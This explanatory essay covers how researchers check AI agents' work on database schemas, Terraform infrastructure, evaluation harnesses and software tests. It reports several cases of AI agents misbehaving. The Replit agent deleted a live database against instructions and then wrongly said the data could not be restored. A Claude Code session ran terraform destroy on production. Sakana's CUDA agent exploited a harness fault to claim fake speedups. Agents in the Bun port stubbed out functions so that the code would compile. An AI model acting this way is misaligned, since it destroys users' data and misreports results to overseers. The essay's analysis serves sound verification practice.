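| Types and units | Pressure is a number, and the date is a date | A clinic writes 4 March as 03/04, and the database reads 3 April |
| Allowed values | 40 to 300 | A nurse enters the lower of the two pressures, 80, instead of the upper one |
| How to mark missing data | An empty field | The field is empty both when the patient stayed away and when the device failed |
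| Links between tables | Each reading belongs to a patient in the patient table | The reading links to a real patient, but the wrong one |

The same decisions arise outside databases. When a program needs a model's answer in fixed fields, a format such as JSON Schema lists the fields, their types and which ones the model may leave out. Researchers who extract data from papers or patient records use a coding scheme, which lists the facts to collect and the codes for recording them. The scheme has to specify whether a paper that reports three trials gets one row or three. *ScheMatiQ* (2026) describes a system that designs such tables from a research question and a set of documents. The system usually identified correctly what a row should represent, but did less well on documents with many observations.

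### How a results table turns 30% into 83%

Suppose an agent sets up an experiment that tests AI models on 1,000 tasks. It designs a table with columns for the model, the task and the result, and makes the first two the key:

```
PRIMARY KEY (model, task)
```

This allows one row for each model on each task. The agent also writes a harness, here the program that runs the tests. If a model fails a task, the harness tries again, up to five attempts in all, and each new result overwrites the last. Suppose that one model succeeds with probability 0.3 on every attempt, independently of the others. On average, this happens:

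| Attempt | Tasks tried | New passes | Rows that show a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 510 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 | 657 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 760 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 832 |

A row shows a failure only if all five attempts failed. If the model succeeds on 30% of single attempts, this happens with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the table shows a success rate of about 83%.

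Every row is valid, with a real model, a real task, a result of "passed" or "failed", and a unique key. The 83% correctly measures how often the model succeeds within five attempts. But a paper would be wrong to present it as the single-attempt rate or compare it with the rate for a model that had only one attempt.

The question that exposes the fault is whether two real things can share a key. The model's first and second attempts at task 17 are separate events, but both have the key "this model, task 17", so the second erases the first. A reviewer who knows that models often give different answers to the same task will see why this matters. A corrected schema stores one row per attempt:

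```
CREATE TABLE attempts (
  run_id   text,
  model    text,
  task     text,
  attempt  integer CHECK (attempt BETWEEN 1 AND 5),
  outcome  text NOT NULL
           CHECK (outcome IN ('passed', 'failed', 'crashed')),
  PRIMARY KEY (run_id, model, task, attempt)
);
```

The `run_id` separates this month's experiment from a repeat next month. The outcome "crashed" covers faults in the harness, such as a lost connection, which are a legitimate reason to retry. The harness must also add a row for each attempt instead of overwriting an earlier one.

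If nothing crashes, the researcher can now calculate both figures: 30% of tasks passed on the first attempt and 83% within five. Averaging all the rows would also give 30% here, but only because every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves 500 of the tasks and never solves the other 500. The first group produces 500 passes and the second produces 2,500 failures, so the average over all rows is 500/3,000, or 17%, although the model passes half the tasks on its first attempt. To calculate the first-attempt pass rate correctly, the researcher therefore has to know to average only the rows for first attempts.

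### Four questions for the reviewer

A researcher first needs to know whether two real things can share a key, because a mistake there can destroy data. *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset on respiratory viruses that splits its 151 subjects across seven files, with subject numbers starting again at 1 in each file. In one of five runs, an agent proposed the subject number alone as the key. With that key, a database would reject a second subject number 1, but a loading program that keeps one row per number would avoid the error message. The table would then contain 30 subjects instead of 151, and most samples would be linked to the wrong person.

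To answer this question, the reviewer has to know who assigns the identifiers and within what scope they are unique. In another dataset, agents identified protein measurements by gene symbol. That fails because the laboratory used aptamers, molecules that each bind to a particular target, and several aptamers can share a gene symbol. A program can find such repeats in existing data, but it can't determine whether future data will contain them. If the virus dataset had arrived one file at a time, the subject number would have looked like a valid key. Some projects choose identifiers that prevent such repeats. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* describes a team that numbered its own medical terms from 2,000,000,000 upwards so that they could never clash with the standard ones.

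The reverse question is whether one thing can appear twice, and answering it takes knowledge of what counts as the same thing in the field. When Rankothge and colleagues changed the capital letters in one sample's name as a test, their program flagged the two names as near-duplicates and left the decision to a person. The same fact can also appear in two places. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (Félix, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital schema by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each record of a visit linked to a department and, separately, to a hospital. Since every department already belongs to a hospital, the database could record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B.

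A researcher must also know whether the schema distinguishes missing values from zero. If an instrument reads 10 and 20 and then fails, the mean reading is 15, but recording the failure as 0 lowers it to 10. The researcher must know why a value might be missing. A laboratory may have lost the sample, found less of a substance than its instrument can detect, or had no reason to run the test, and an analyst may need to treat these cases differently. Zero can also be a code. OMOP, a common layout for research on patient records, gives every medical concept a number. In *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026), which translates another record format into OMOP, zero means no suitable concept exists. The team found no standard concept for 8.59% of its main concept identifiers. An analyst who counts patients by concept number without knowing this could group unrelated conditions together.

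Finally, the reviewer must look for rules of the field that the schema fails to express. This is the hardest part, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In the hospital example from Félix and colleagues, visitors borrow identification cards and return them. The model Qwen-3 linked each card to at most one visitor, but a card can have many visitors over time, though only one at once. The schema therefore needs a record of each loan, with a start and an end, and a rule that two loans of the same card can't overlap. Without those records, the security team could not find out who held a card last Tuesday. A database expert might not think to ask whether cards are reused, which anyone who has worked at a reception desk would know.

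### How good are the schemas that models write?

Few studies have had experts judge schemas written by language models, and those are small. Félix and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 three increasingly complex descriptions of the same hospital, written without database jargon. Each model produced nine schemas, three under each of three kinds of instruction. Evaluators graded the schemas on 26 points, but the paper doesn't state how many evaluators there were. The best combination was GPT-5.1 with an extra round in which it checked and corrected its own work. It met 65% of the points overall but only 33% of those about completeness, such as whether the schema covered every requirement. Qwen-3 with the same checking scored 100% for clarity and 0% for completeness, so a schema that is easy to read can still leave out most of what the researcher needs.

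Experts rated ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, more highly. In Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2025), *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models*, two experienced knowledge engineers graded ontologies written by OpenAI's o1-preview as they would student coursework. The ontologies had to cover 15 questions each on music, theatre and hospitals. The engineers judged 96% to 100% of the questions adequately covered with the better of two prompting methods, and 73% to 90% with the other. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

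Yet all the generated files contained mistakes about which kinds of thing a relation can connect. One common mistake in the wider test was to give a relation two starting types. Suppose an ontology has one line applying "has a name" to persons and another applying it to hospitals. In the standard language for ontologies, the two lines together mean that anything with a name is both a person and a hospital. The file is valid, but software that reasons from it will infer that every named hospital is a person.

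A larger study suggests that incomplete requests cause much of the trouble. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models written requirements for 757 databases and compared the results with existing schemas. The best models reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of about 0.6 for naming the right tables, but none exceeded 0.27 for the links between tables. The scoring is harsh because it counts a design that differs from the existing schema as wrong even if it would work. But when GPT-5.4-mini described an existing schema in full and another model rebuilt it from the description, the score for links on one collection was 0.909, compared with 0.228 when the description was a short summary. The models could write the links when told what they were, but a researcher who asks for a database in two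 sentences leaves the agent to decide them.

Rankothge and colleagues had agents design schemas for existing data, then used a program with 39 types of check to compare each design with the files. Across five runs on each of four biomedical datasets, 9 of the 20 first proposals failed at least one check, all on two of the datasets. The agents repaired eight after feedback, and a reviewer fixed the last with a one-line request. Model use cost less than $0.50 per dataset. These results are encouraging, but the team judged its own system, and its method needs data to check against, which someone designing a new experiment doesn't have yet. Even after the experiment, such a program would find no repeated keys in the results table with the 83%.

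### Translating between medical data models

Hospitals store the same facts in different layouts, so anyone combining their data has to decide which fields match. The data is often converted to OMOP or to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. More studies have examined this matching than schema design, but most compare a model's answers with an existing translation instead of asking experts to judge each answer.

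The most favourable result comes from Adams, Perkins and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Digital Health Barriers Through a Large Language Model–Based Tool*. Their tool used GPT-3 to match 76 terms from trials on chronic pain and opioid use with OMOP concepts, and two clinical informaticists independently reviewed every match. The text reports precision of 0.92 to 0.99 and recall of 0.88 to 0.97, depending on how close a match the tool required, but the table gives different ranges, with recall as low as 0.66 at the strictest setting. Some terms were easy to match, such as "Not Hispanic or Latino", which has an exact counterpart.

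Choosing the exact field is harder. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, asked GPT-4o to match 65 columns from an intensive-care database to fields in FHIR. At best it got 80.6% right, counting an answer as right if any of up to three suggestions matched. The model usually found the right part of FHIR but then picked the wrong field within it. For example, the time when a patient enters a unit belongs in the field for the start of the stay. If it were put in the field for the end, FHIR would accept it because both fields hold times, but every stay would have the wrong end time.

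*Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models* (Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 errors in 2,583 matches by three chatbots, or about 12%. Observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs, accounted for 44% of the errors. The team ran each task three times, and as in the retry example, the results depend heavily on how the runs are counted. On one data model, ChatGPT matched 90% of the fields correctly in at least one run, but only 23% in all three.

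These figures are weak evidence about the best current models, because the chatbot tests date from early 2025 and GPT-4o is older still. The standards of comparison are also uneven. *CQ4OE* (2026), a newer test for ontologies, points out that earlier evaluations rarely specified which parts of an ontology each requirement needs.

Models seem useful when specialists handle the difficult cases. *Kineret* reports that a hospital network in Israel mapped about 85% of its terms to OMOP automatically, with an accuracy above 0.9. Specialists, including laboratory staff and pharmacists, worked on the rest. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* reports that people who used a model-assisted tool to add terms to a clinical vocabulary created 83% fewer duplicates and broke 72% fewer of the vocabulary's rules.

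### Valid output with wrong values

Even a good schema can't guarantee that the values a model puts into it are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that describes someone as a country music artist and composer. A model returned "American country music artist" and "composer". This answer is valid because the schema requires a list of text entries, but the source text doesn't support the word "American".

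The team gave 21 models a question, a schema and a source text, and compared every value with a reference answer. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only about 47% of its answers were right in every field. The best model on each kind of source got this share of individual values right:

| Source | Best share of correct values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 83.0% |
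| Text extracted from images of documents | 67.2% |
| Transcripts of meetings | 23.7% |

Some of these errors are harmless. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American", and so does a correct value in the wrong place in a list. The team also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where it could. It works for JigsawStack, a company that appears to have its own model in the ranking. But the gap between fitting the schema and being right is too large for these details to fully explain.

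A format check can miss most errors in medical coding. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, models chose codes for studies of drug safety and effectiveness, and 364 of 477 mappings differed from the experts' choice. Only five of the 364 involved a malformed or non-existent code. In 268 cases the model left out codes that the experts included, and in 62 it used a different coding system, often with codes that were valid in that system. Another agent, which codes laboratory terms, checks its answers by confirming that each code exists and has the right format, but *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* warns that this does not establish that the code has the right meaning.

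Data extracted from papers can go wrong in the same way. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows in a table of facts about published studies, so that real facts appeared under the wrong heading or beside the wrong study. They then asked a model to check the table. It missed all 40 cells that these swaps made wrong, and cited page numbers to support them.

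### Why late discovery is expensive

An agent that designs a table often also writes the code that fills it and the analysis that reads it, so each step depends on the schema. Similarly, *Text2Schema* (2025) points out that a mistake in the first sketch of a database carries over into its tables and rules unless someone corrects it first. Rankothge and colleagues note that every later analysis of the virus dataset would inherit the mixed-up subjects, and that nobody could trace the cause without a record of what the agent did. They don't measure how much work such a correction would take.

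Researchers can repair some of these errors. If the seven original files survive, a researcher can reload them with a better key, recover all 151 subjects, rerun the analyses and correct any papers. In another case, the team's export of COVID-19 data lacked the codes that distinguish one aptamer from another. The team's program set aside 32,453 rows instead of merging them, so the team learned which columns were missing.

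The overwritten results table is worse, because the missing information was never in it. Suppose the researcher has only the final table, which shows a pass for 83% of tasks. The model may have had a 30% chance of passing on every attempt, or it may solve 83% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. The table would be the same in both cases, although the single-attempt pass rate would be 30% in the first and 83% in the second. The researcher could tell them apart from the harness's logs, if it kept any and no clean-up job has deleted them. Otherwise the researcher has to run the experiment again, provided the model is still available. A clinic whose schema allowed one blood-pressure reading per patient per day can't do the same, because last year's evening readings can't be taken now.

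## What must a researcher know to check infrastructure code?

Infrastructure code creates the database, and a one-word edit to it can delete every record. It also sets how long each experiment may run, who can read the data and where the backups go. Programs can check that the code is well formed, but a reviewer has to know what infrastructure already exists, which parts hold irreplaceable data, and how the settings affect the results.

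### How Terraform decides what to do

Terraform, a widely used tool from the company HashiCorp, manages machines, storage and databases rented from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user describes what should exist in text files called the configuration. For the blood-pressure study, the configuration might include this database (some required settings are left out):

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "readings" {
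  identifier          = "bp-readings"
  engine              = "postgres"
  allocated_storage   = 50
  storage_encrypted   = false
  skip_final_snapshot = true
}
```

Terraform also keeps a state file, which records what it has created and links each entry in the configuration to a real object at AWS. The command `terraform plan` compares the two and lists what Terraform would do:

| In the configuration | In the state file | Terraform proposes to |
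|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create the object |
| Yes, with different settings | Yes | Change or replace it |
| No | Yes | Destroy it |

The command `terraform apply` carries out the plan, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file. Both normally show the plan and wait for a person to type "yes", but the `-auto-approve` option skips this confirmation.

The accuracy of a Terraform plan depends on the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything again, even if everything is already running. If the file lists another project's objects, Terraform may plan to delete them.

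### A plan that deletes the readings

Suppose an ethics committee asks the team to encrypt the patients' data. The agent changes `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`. The command `terraform validate` reports that the configuration is valid, because the setting exists and accepts the value `true`. The plan, shortened, looks like this:

```
# aws_db_instance.readings must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "readings" {
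      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS cannot turn on encryption for an existing database of this kind, so Terraform would delete the database and create an encrypted one with the same name. The new database would contain no readings, because Terraform manages the database server and does not copy its rows. A reader who expects a small edit might still find "0 to change" reassuring. The command would report success after replacing the database, and a later plan would show no changes because the encrypted database would match the configuration.

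A reviewer can't tell from the last line of the plan alone whether data is at risk. The line would be identical if Terraform had to replace the computer that runs the nightly analysis, but the team would lose nothing as long as that computer stored its results elsewhere. Increasing the database's storage from 50 to 100 gigabytes would give "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy" and keep the readings. The reviewer has to know which objects hold data, and that "replace" means "delete and start again".

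The reviewer must also know which copies would survive if the database were deleted. With `skip_final_snapshot = true`, AWS doesn't save a last copy before deletion. AWS also makes automatic backups, but by default Terraform has AWS delete them along with the database. A safe procedure is to save a copy by hand, encrypt the copy, create a new database from it and compare the contents before deleting the original.

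Two settings would have blocked the deletion. With `deletion_protection`, AWS refuses to delete the database until someone turns the protection off. With `prevent_destroy`, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete it. However, `prevent_destroy` is part of the database's entry in the configuration, so an agent that removes the whole entry removes this protection too.

### Infrastructure that changes the finding

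Researchers use similar code to run experiments, and many mistakes in it never produce an error message:

| Component | What it does | A mistake that goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Shares a cluster of computers among users | Ten repeats of an experiment all use the same random seed |
| Training pipeline | Prepares data, trains a model and saves its progress | After an interruption, training resumes from another experiment's saved model |
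| Evaluation harness | Gives a model test tasks and records the results | A task that runs out of time counts as a wrong answer |
| Permissions | Control who can read or change the data | Strangers can open the patients' readings |
| Backups | Keep copies of the data | The copies disappear when someone deletes the original |

In the repeated-seed case, the scheduler starts ten jobs and gives each its own number, but the training script never uses the number. The ten results are nearly identical, so the paper reports that the method is remarkably stable. Someone who has trained such models would know roughly how much the results should vary.

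The name of a permission can mislead a reader by sounding narrower than the access it grants. In AWS's older access controls for storage, the group "Authenticated Users" includes anyone in the world with an AWS account. If an agent gives this group access to readings meant for two colleagues, a test of whether those colleagues can open the readings will pass, even though strangers can open them too.

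A time limit can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent sets a ten-minute limit for each of 1,000 tasks. Model A can solve 600, but 100 of those take it 12 minutes each. Model B can solve 550, all in under ten minutes. The harness reports 500 for A and 550 for B. These scores are right for a claim about what the models can do in ten minutes, but wrong for a claim about which model can solve more tasks. As in the example where retries turned a 30% success rate into 83%, every recorded value is valid. A reviewer can catch the problem by checking the running times, because many runs would stop at exactly ten minutes.

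### How good is infrastructure code written by models?

Infrastructure code can parse without deploying, deploy without doing what the user wanted, and do what the user wanted without being secure. *IaC-Eval*, an early benchmark published by Kon, Liu and colleagues in 2024, tested whether code matched the user's intent. Each of its 458 AWS tasks had a specification of what the result should contain. GPT-4 got 19.36% right on the first attempt, compared with 86.6% on a popular test of Python programming.

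By 2025 models rarely made syntax errors. The benchmark *Multi-IaC-Eval* found that they produced well-formed code more than 95% of the time in several configuration languages, but still had trouble matching the request. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, also from 2025, Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured the other properties separately on 153 realistic tasks:

| Property | Result |
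|---|---|
| Deploys on the first attempt | 30.2% for Claude 3.5, 26.8% for Claude 3.7 |
| Deploys within 25 rounds of correction | 98% for both |
| Matches the user's intent | 25.2% |
| Passes the security checks | 8.4% |

The rounds of correction worked because a failed deployment produces an error message, which the model can use to repair the code. The model gets no such message when it sets up the wrong kind of storage or leaves it open to the public. The 8.4% may sound worse than it is, since security rules vary in importance and breaking one doesn't necessarily let an attacker in.

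Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues found a similar gap in a December 2025 study. Giving a model structured information about Terraform's settings raised its overall success rate from 27.1% to 62.6%. With this help, 75.3% of its programs passed the technical checks, so about one in six of those that passed still did not do what the user had asked.

All these figures come from older models, and the best current ones probably do better. But writing a new configuration for an empty account is safer than editing a live configuration, where an agent can destroy existing data.

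### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that changes the database's structure, and the records disappeared.

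The agent later wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked", but a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of the cause. It is clearer that a safeguard was missing, because Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as an instruction in the chat and the agent still had full access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

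The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

### The course platform

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes a deletion that began with a missing Terraform state file. He founded DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. On 26 February 2026, he was using the agent Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

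1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore proposed to create a long list of objects that already existed. He noticed the list and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's own command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder, including the old state file, to the new computer.
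3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent could not finish the deletion with AWS's tool. It proposed `terraform destroy` instead, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The automatic backups went too.

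Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop that gave the automation a wrong picture of what existed. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by the time the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the state file correctly described the live platform, and the command deleted exactly what the file listed. The agent's argument for running the command would have been reasonable a few minutes earlier, when the file listed only the duplicates.

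No one checked the list of objects to be destroyed, which would have included the course database. Grigorev knew enough to understand such a list. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he teaches Terraform in his own courses. He blames himself for letting the agent run the plan, apply and destroy commands, and for relying on backups he had never fully tested.

Grigorev could see in AWS's records that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support team found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the records of the older courses would have been permanently lost.

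Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared storage, protects the database against deletion in both Terraform and AWS, and makes backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program restores a backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored, but would not reveal rows missing from other tables. Agents can still write a plan, but Grigorev reads it and runs the commands himself.

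### How a harness credited kernels that did no work

A faulty evaluation harness can go unnoticed for longer than a missing database because it can keep producing plausible numbers. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes CUDA kernels, programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana reported that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Outside users tested some of them within about a day. One kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster than the standard version was actually about three times slower.

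The harness was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right answer before crediting it with a speed-up. In simplified form, the check failed like this:

1. The harness ran PyTorch's version, which left the right answer in a block of memory.
2. The program released the block for reuse without erasing it.
3. The new kernel asked for a block to hold its own answer and received the same one.
4. The kernel did little or none of the calculation and returned the block, which still contained the right answer.
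5. The harness compared the two answers, found that they matched, and recorded the kernel's very short running time.

If PyTorch takes 15 milliseconds and the kernel returns after 0.1 milliseconds, the harness reports a 150-fold speed-up. Both programs have run, their answers match and the division is correct. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code and found other loopholes, and said it had made the harness more robust. The agent produced many versions of each kernel and kept those with the best scores, so the search favoured any version that exploited the fault, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

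A reviewer could have become suspicious without reading the harness, by working out how fast the calculation can possibly run. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

A processor that can do 60 trillion operations per second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds to do 140 billion operations. A kernel that finished in 0.1 milliseconds would be running more than 20 times faster than the hardware allows, unless it avoided most of the operations. To notice this, the reviewer has to know the processor's limits and the usual number of operations. A programmer who knows how graphics processors reuse memory could also test the harness by filling the released memory with random numbers before each kernel runs.

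### The port of Bun to Rust

The port of Bun is a much more successful example. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

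Nobody could read a million new lines in that time. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which run the finished program and so work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux, the test suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and no one skipped or deleted any to make the port pass. At first 972 test files failed, but two days later only 23 did.

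Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. Two reviewers saw only the new code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to find faults in it. A reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released a block of memory while another library was still using it. The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get every part to compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

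Sumner also read much of the code, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, so the person who knew the original program best checked part of the work. The task was unusually easy to check because the old program showed what the new one should do. A laboratory that has an agent translate an old analysis script can similarly run both versions on the same data and compare the results, although this won't reveal mistakes that the two versions share. A new experiment can't be checked this way because it has no earlier version to compare with.

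By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified example:

```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)         // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)  // Rust
```

The Zig line always adds the file and then checks the result. The compiler omits the whole Rust line from release builds, so the file is never added, and web pages sometimes failed to update while developers were editing them. The fault did not appear in debug builds, and a reviewer comparing the two lines would need to know this rule of Rust to see it.

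Another fault came from a temporary value. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the agents had set each extra block to hold 64 names instead of 2,048, with a comment that someone should replace the number later. This reduced the maximum from about 8.4 million names to 270,272. Small projects worked normally, but Bun crashed on some real projects that were large enough to reach the limit.

The port was also meant to prevent errors in handling memory. Rust's compiler rules out many of these, except in code that the programmer marks as "unsafe". But two days after Sumner merged the port, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) reported that code without this mark could still use memory that was no longer valid. A tool called Miri can detect such errors while a program runs. According to Rust's documentation, a clean result from Miri covers only that run, so it cannot establish that the code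 is safe in general. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which was written by AI, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and judged that most were removable. In July about 13,000 uses of the "unsafe" keyword remained, in about 4% of the code.

There is also good evidence that the port improved Bun. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Prisma, which runs its customers' programs on Bun, had found that the old version leaked memory and that its connections did not recover after a pause. Prisma tested the port against the same problems and reports that the port handled them perfectly.

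*Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first full release of the Rust version on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues, at least 15 of which involved things that had worked before version 1.4.0. In one case, Bun abandoned internet requests for data too early if their time limit was four seconds or less. A researcher's program that collected data this way could have recorded slow but valid responses as failures. The release notes do not attribute the 15 faults to the port to Rust, and some may come from the many features that Bun's developers added in the same version.

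## Can tests or a second AI model replace the domain expert?

Sumner relied mainly on tests and AI reviewers to check the port of Bun, and many researchers will want to do the same. Tests and AI reviewers catch a large share of an agent's mistakes, and on some tasks an AI reviewer agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. A passing result is more reliable when the check lets fewer wrong outputs through, and a second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Someone who knows the field still has to measure how many mistakes each check misses and whether the checks miss the same ones, and to decide what the research claim means.

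### What a passed check is worth

Let p be the share of an agent's outputs that are right before anyone checks them. Let a be the share of right outputs that a check accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, known as the false acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted output is right is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 300 are right (p = 0.3). A check accepts 95% of the right ones (a = 0.95) and 20% of the wrong ones (b = 0.2). It accepts 285 right results and 140 wrong ones, so only 67% of the accepted results are right. If b were 0.01, the check would accept only 7 wrong results, and 98% of the accepted results would be right.

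The same check is much less useful when the agent is usually wrong. In the study of 700 open Erdős problems, the researchers counted fewer than 2% as addressed. With p = 0.02 and b = 0.2, the check would accept 19 right results and 196 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only about 9% of the accepted results would be right.

Suppose the 425 results accepted in the first example go through a second check with the same a and b. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it accepts about 271 of the 285 right results and 28 of the 140 wrong ones, and the share of accepted results that are right rises from 67% to 91%. If it accepts exactly the same results as the first check, the share stays at 67%.

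A researcher rarely knows b, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. To measure it, an expert has to identify wrong outputs by other means and run the check on them. This takes a large sample if b is low. To be 95% confident that b is below 1%, the expert needs about 300 wrong outputs, and the check has to reject them all.

### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence on tests comes from software, where project maintainers regularly decide whether to accept other people's changes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. An agent reads a problem description and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests the agent has not seen.

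METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers, who were not told who had written each change, also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR adjusted for this strictness by counting 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

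Maintainers rejected some of them because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's style, and others because they failed to solve the problem or broke something else, so the rejections do not mean that half were wrong. A researcher who will run a script once can accept bad style but not a wrong calculation. Anyone who applies the formula therefore has to decide first what counts as right.

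The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share may be different now.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two other projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of those four got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a result that had passed, about a third of the time the original authors took for a whole task. So the agent's work could still be useful, but someone had to find out what was wrong with it.

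### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

Most of these tests required something that was not in the task description. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of Python code had to start showing the types of data a function expects. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

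In the formula, a test like this lowers a. If a check accepts only half of the right outputs and b is still 0.2, the chance that an accepted output is right falls from 67% to 52%. A researcher may also discard good results, or an agent may change correct code until it passes a bad test.

A model can also pass a test because it has seen the answer before. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human solution or specific wording for at least some of the tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A high score on such a test therefore tells a researcher little about how often the model will be right about a new research question, which is what the researcher needs to know.

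OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks.

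This second audit also compared AI reviewers with human ones. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken.

The agents recognised the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers. The largest difference was over tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers were stricter in general, which may explain part of the gap. But tests that check too little are the ones that raise b, so a researcher who asks an agent to review its own tests should look especially for this fault.

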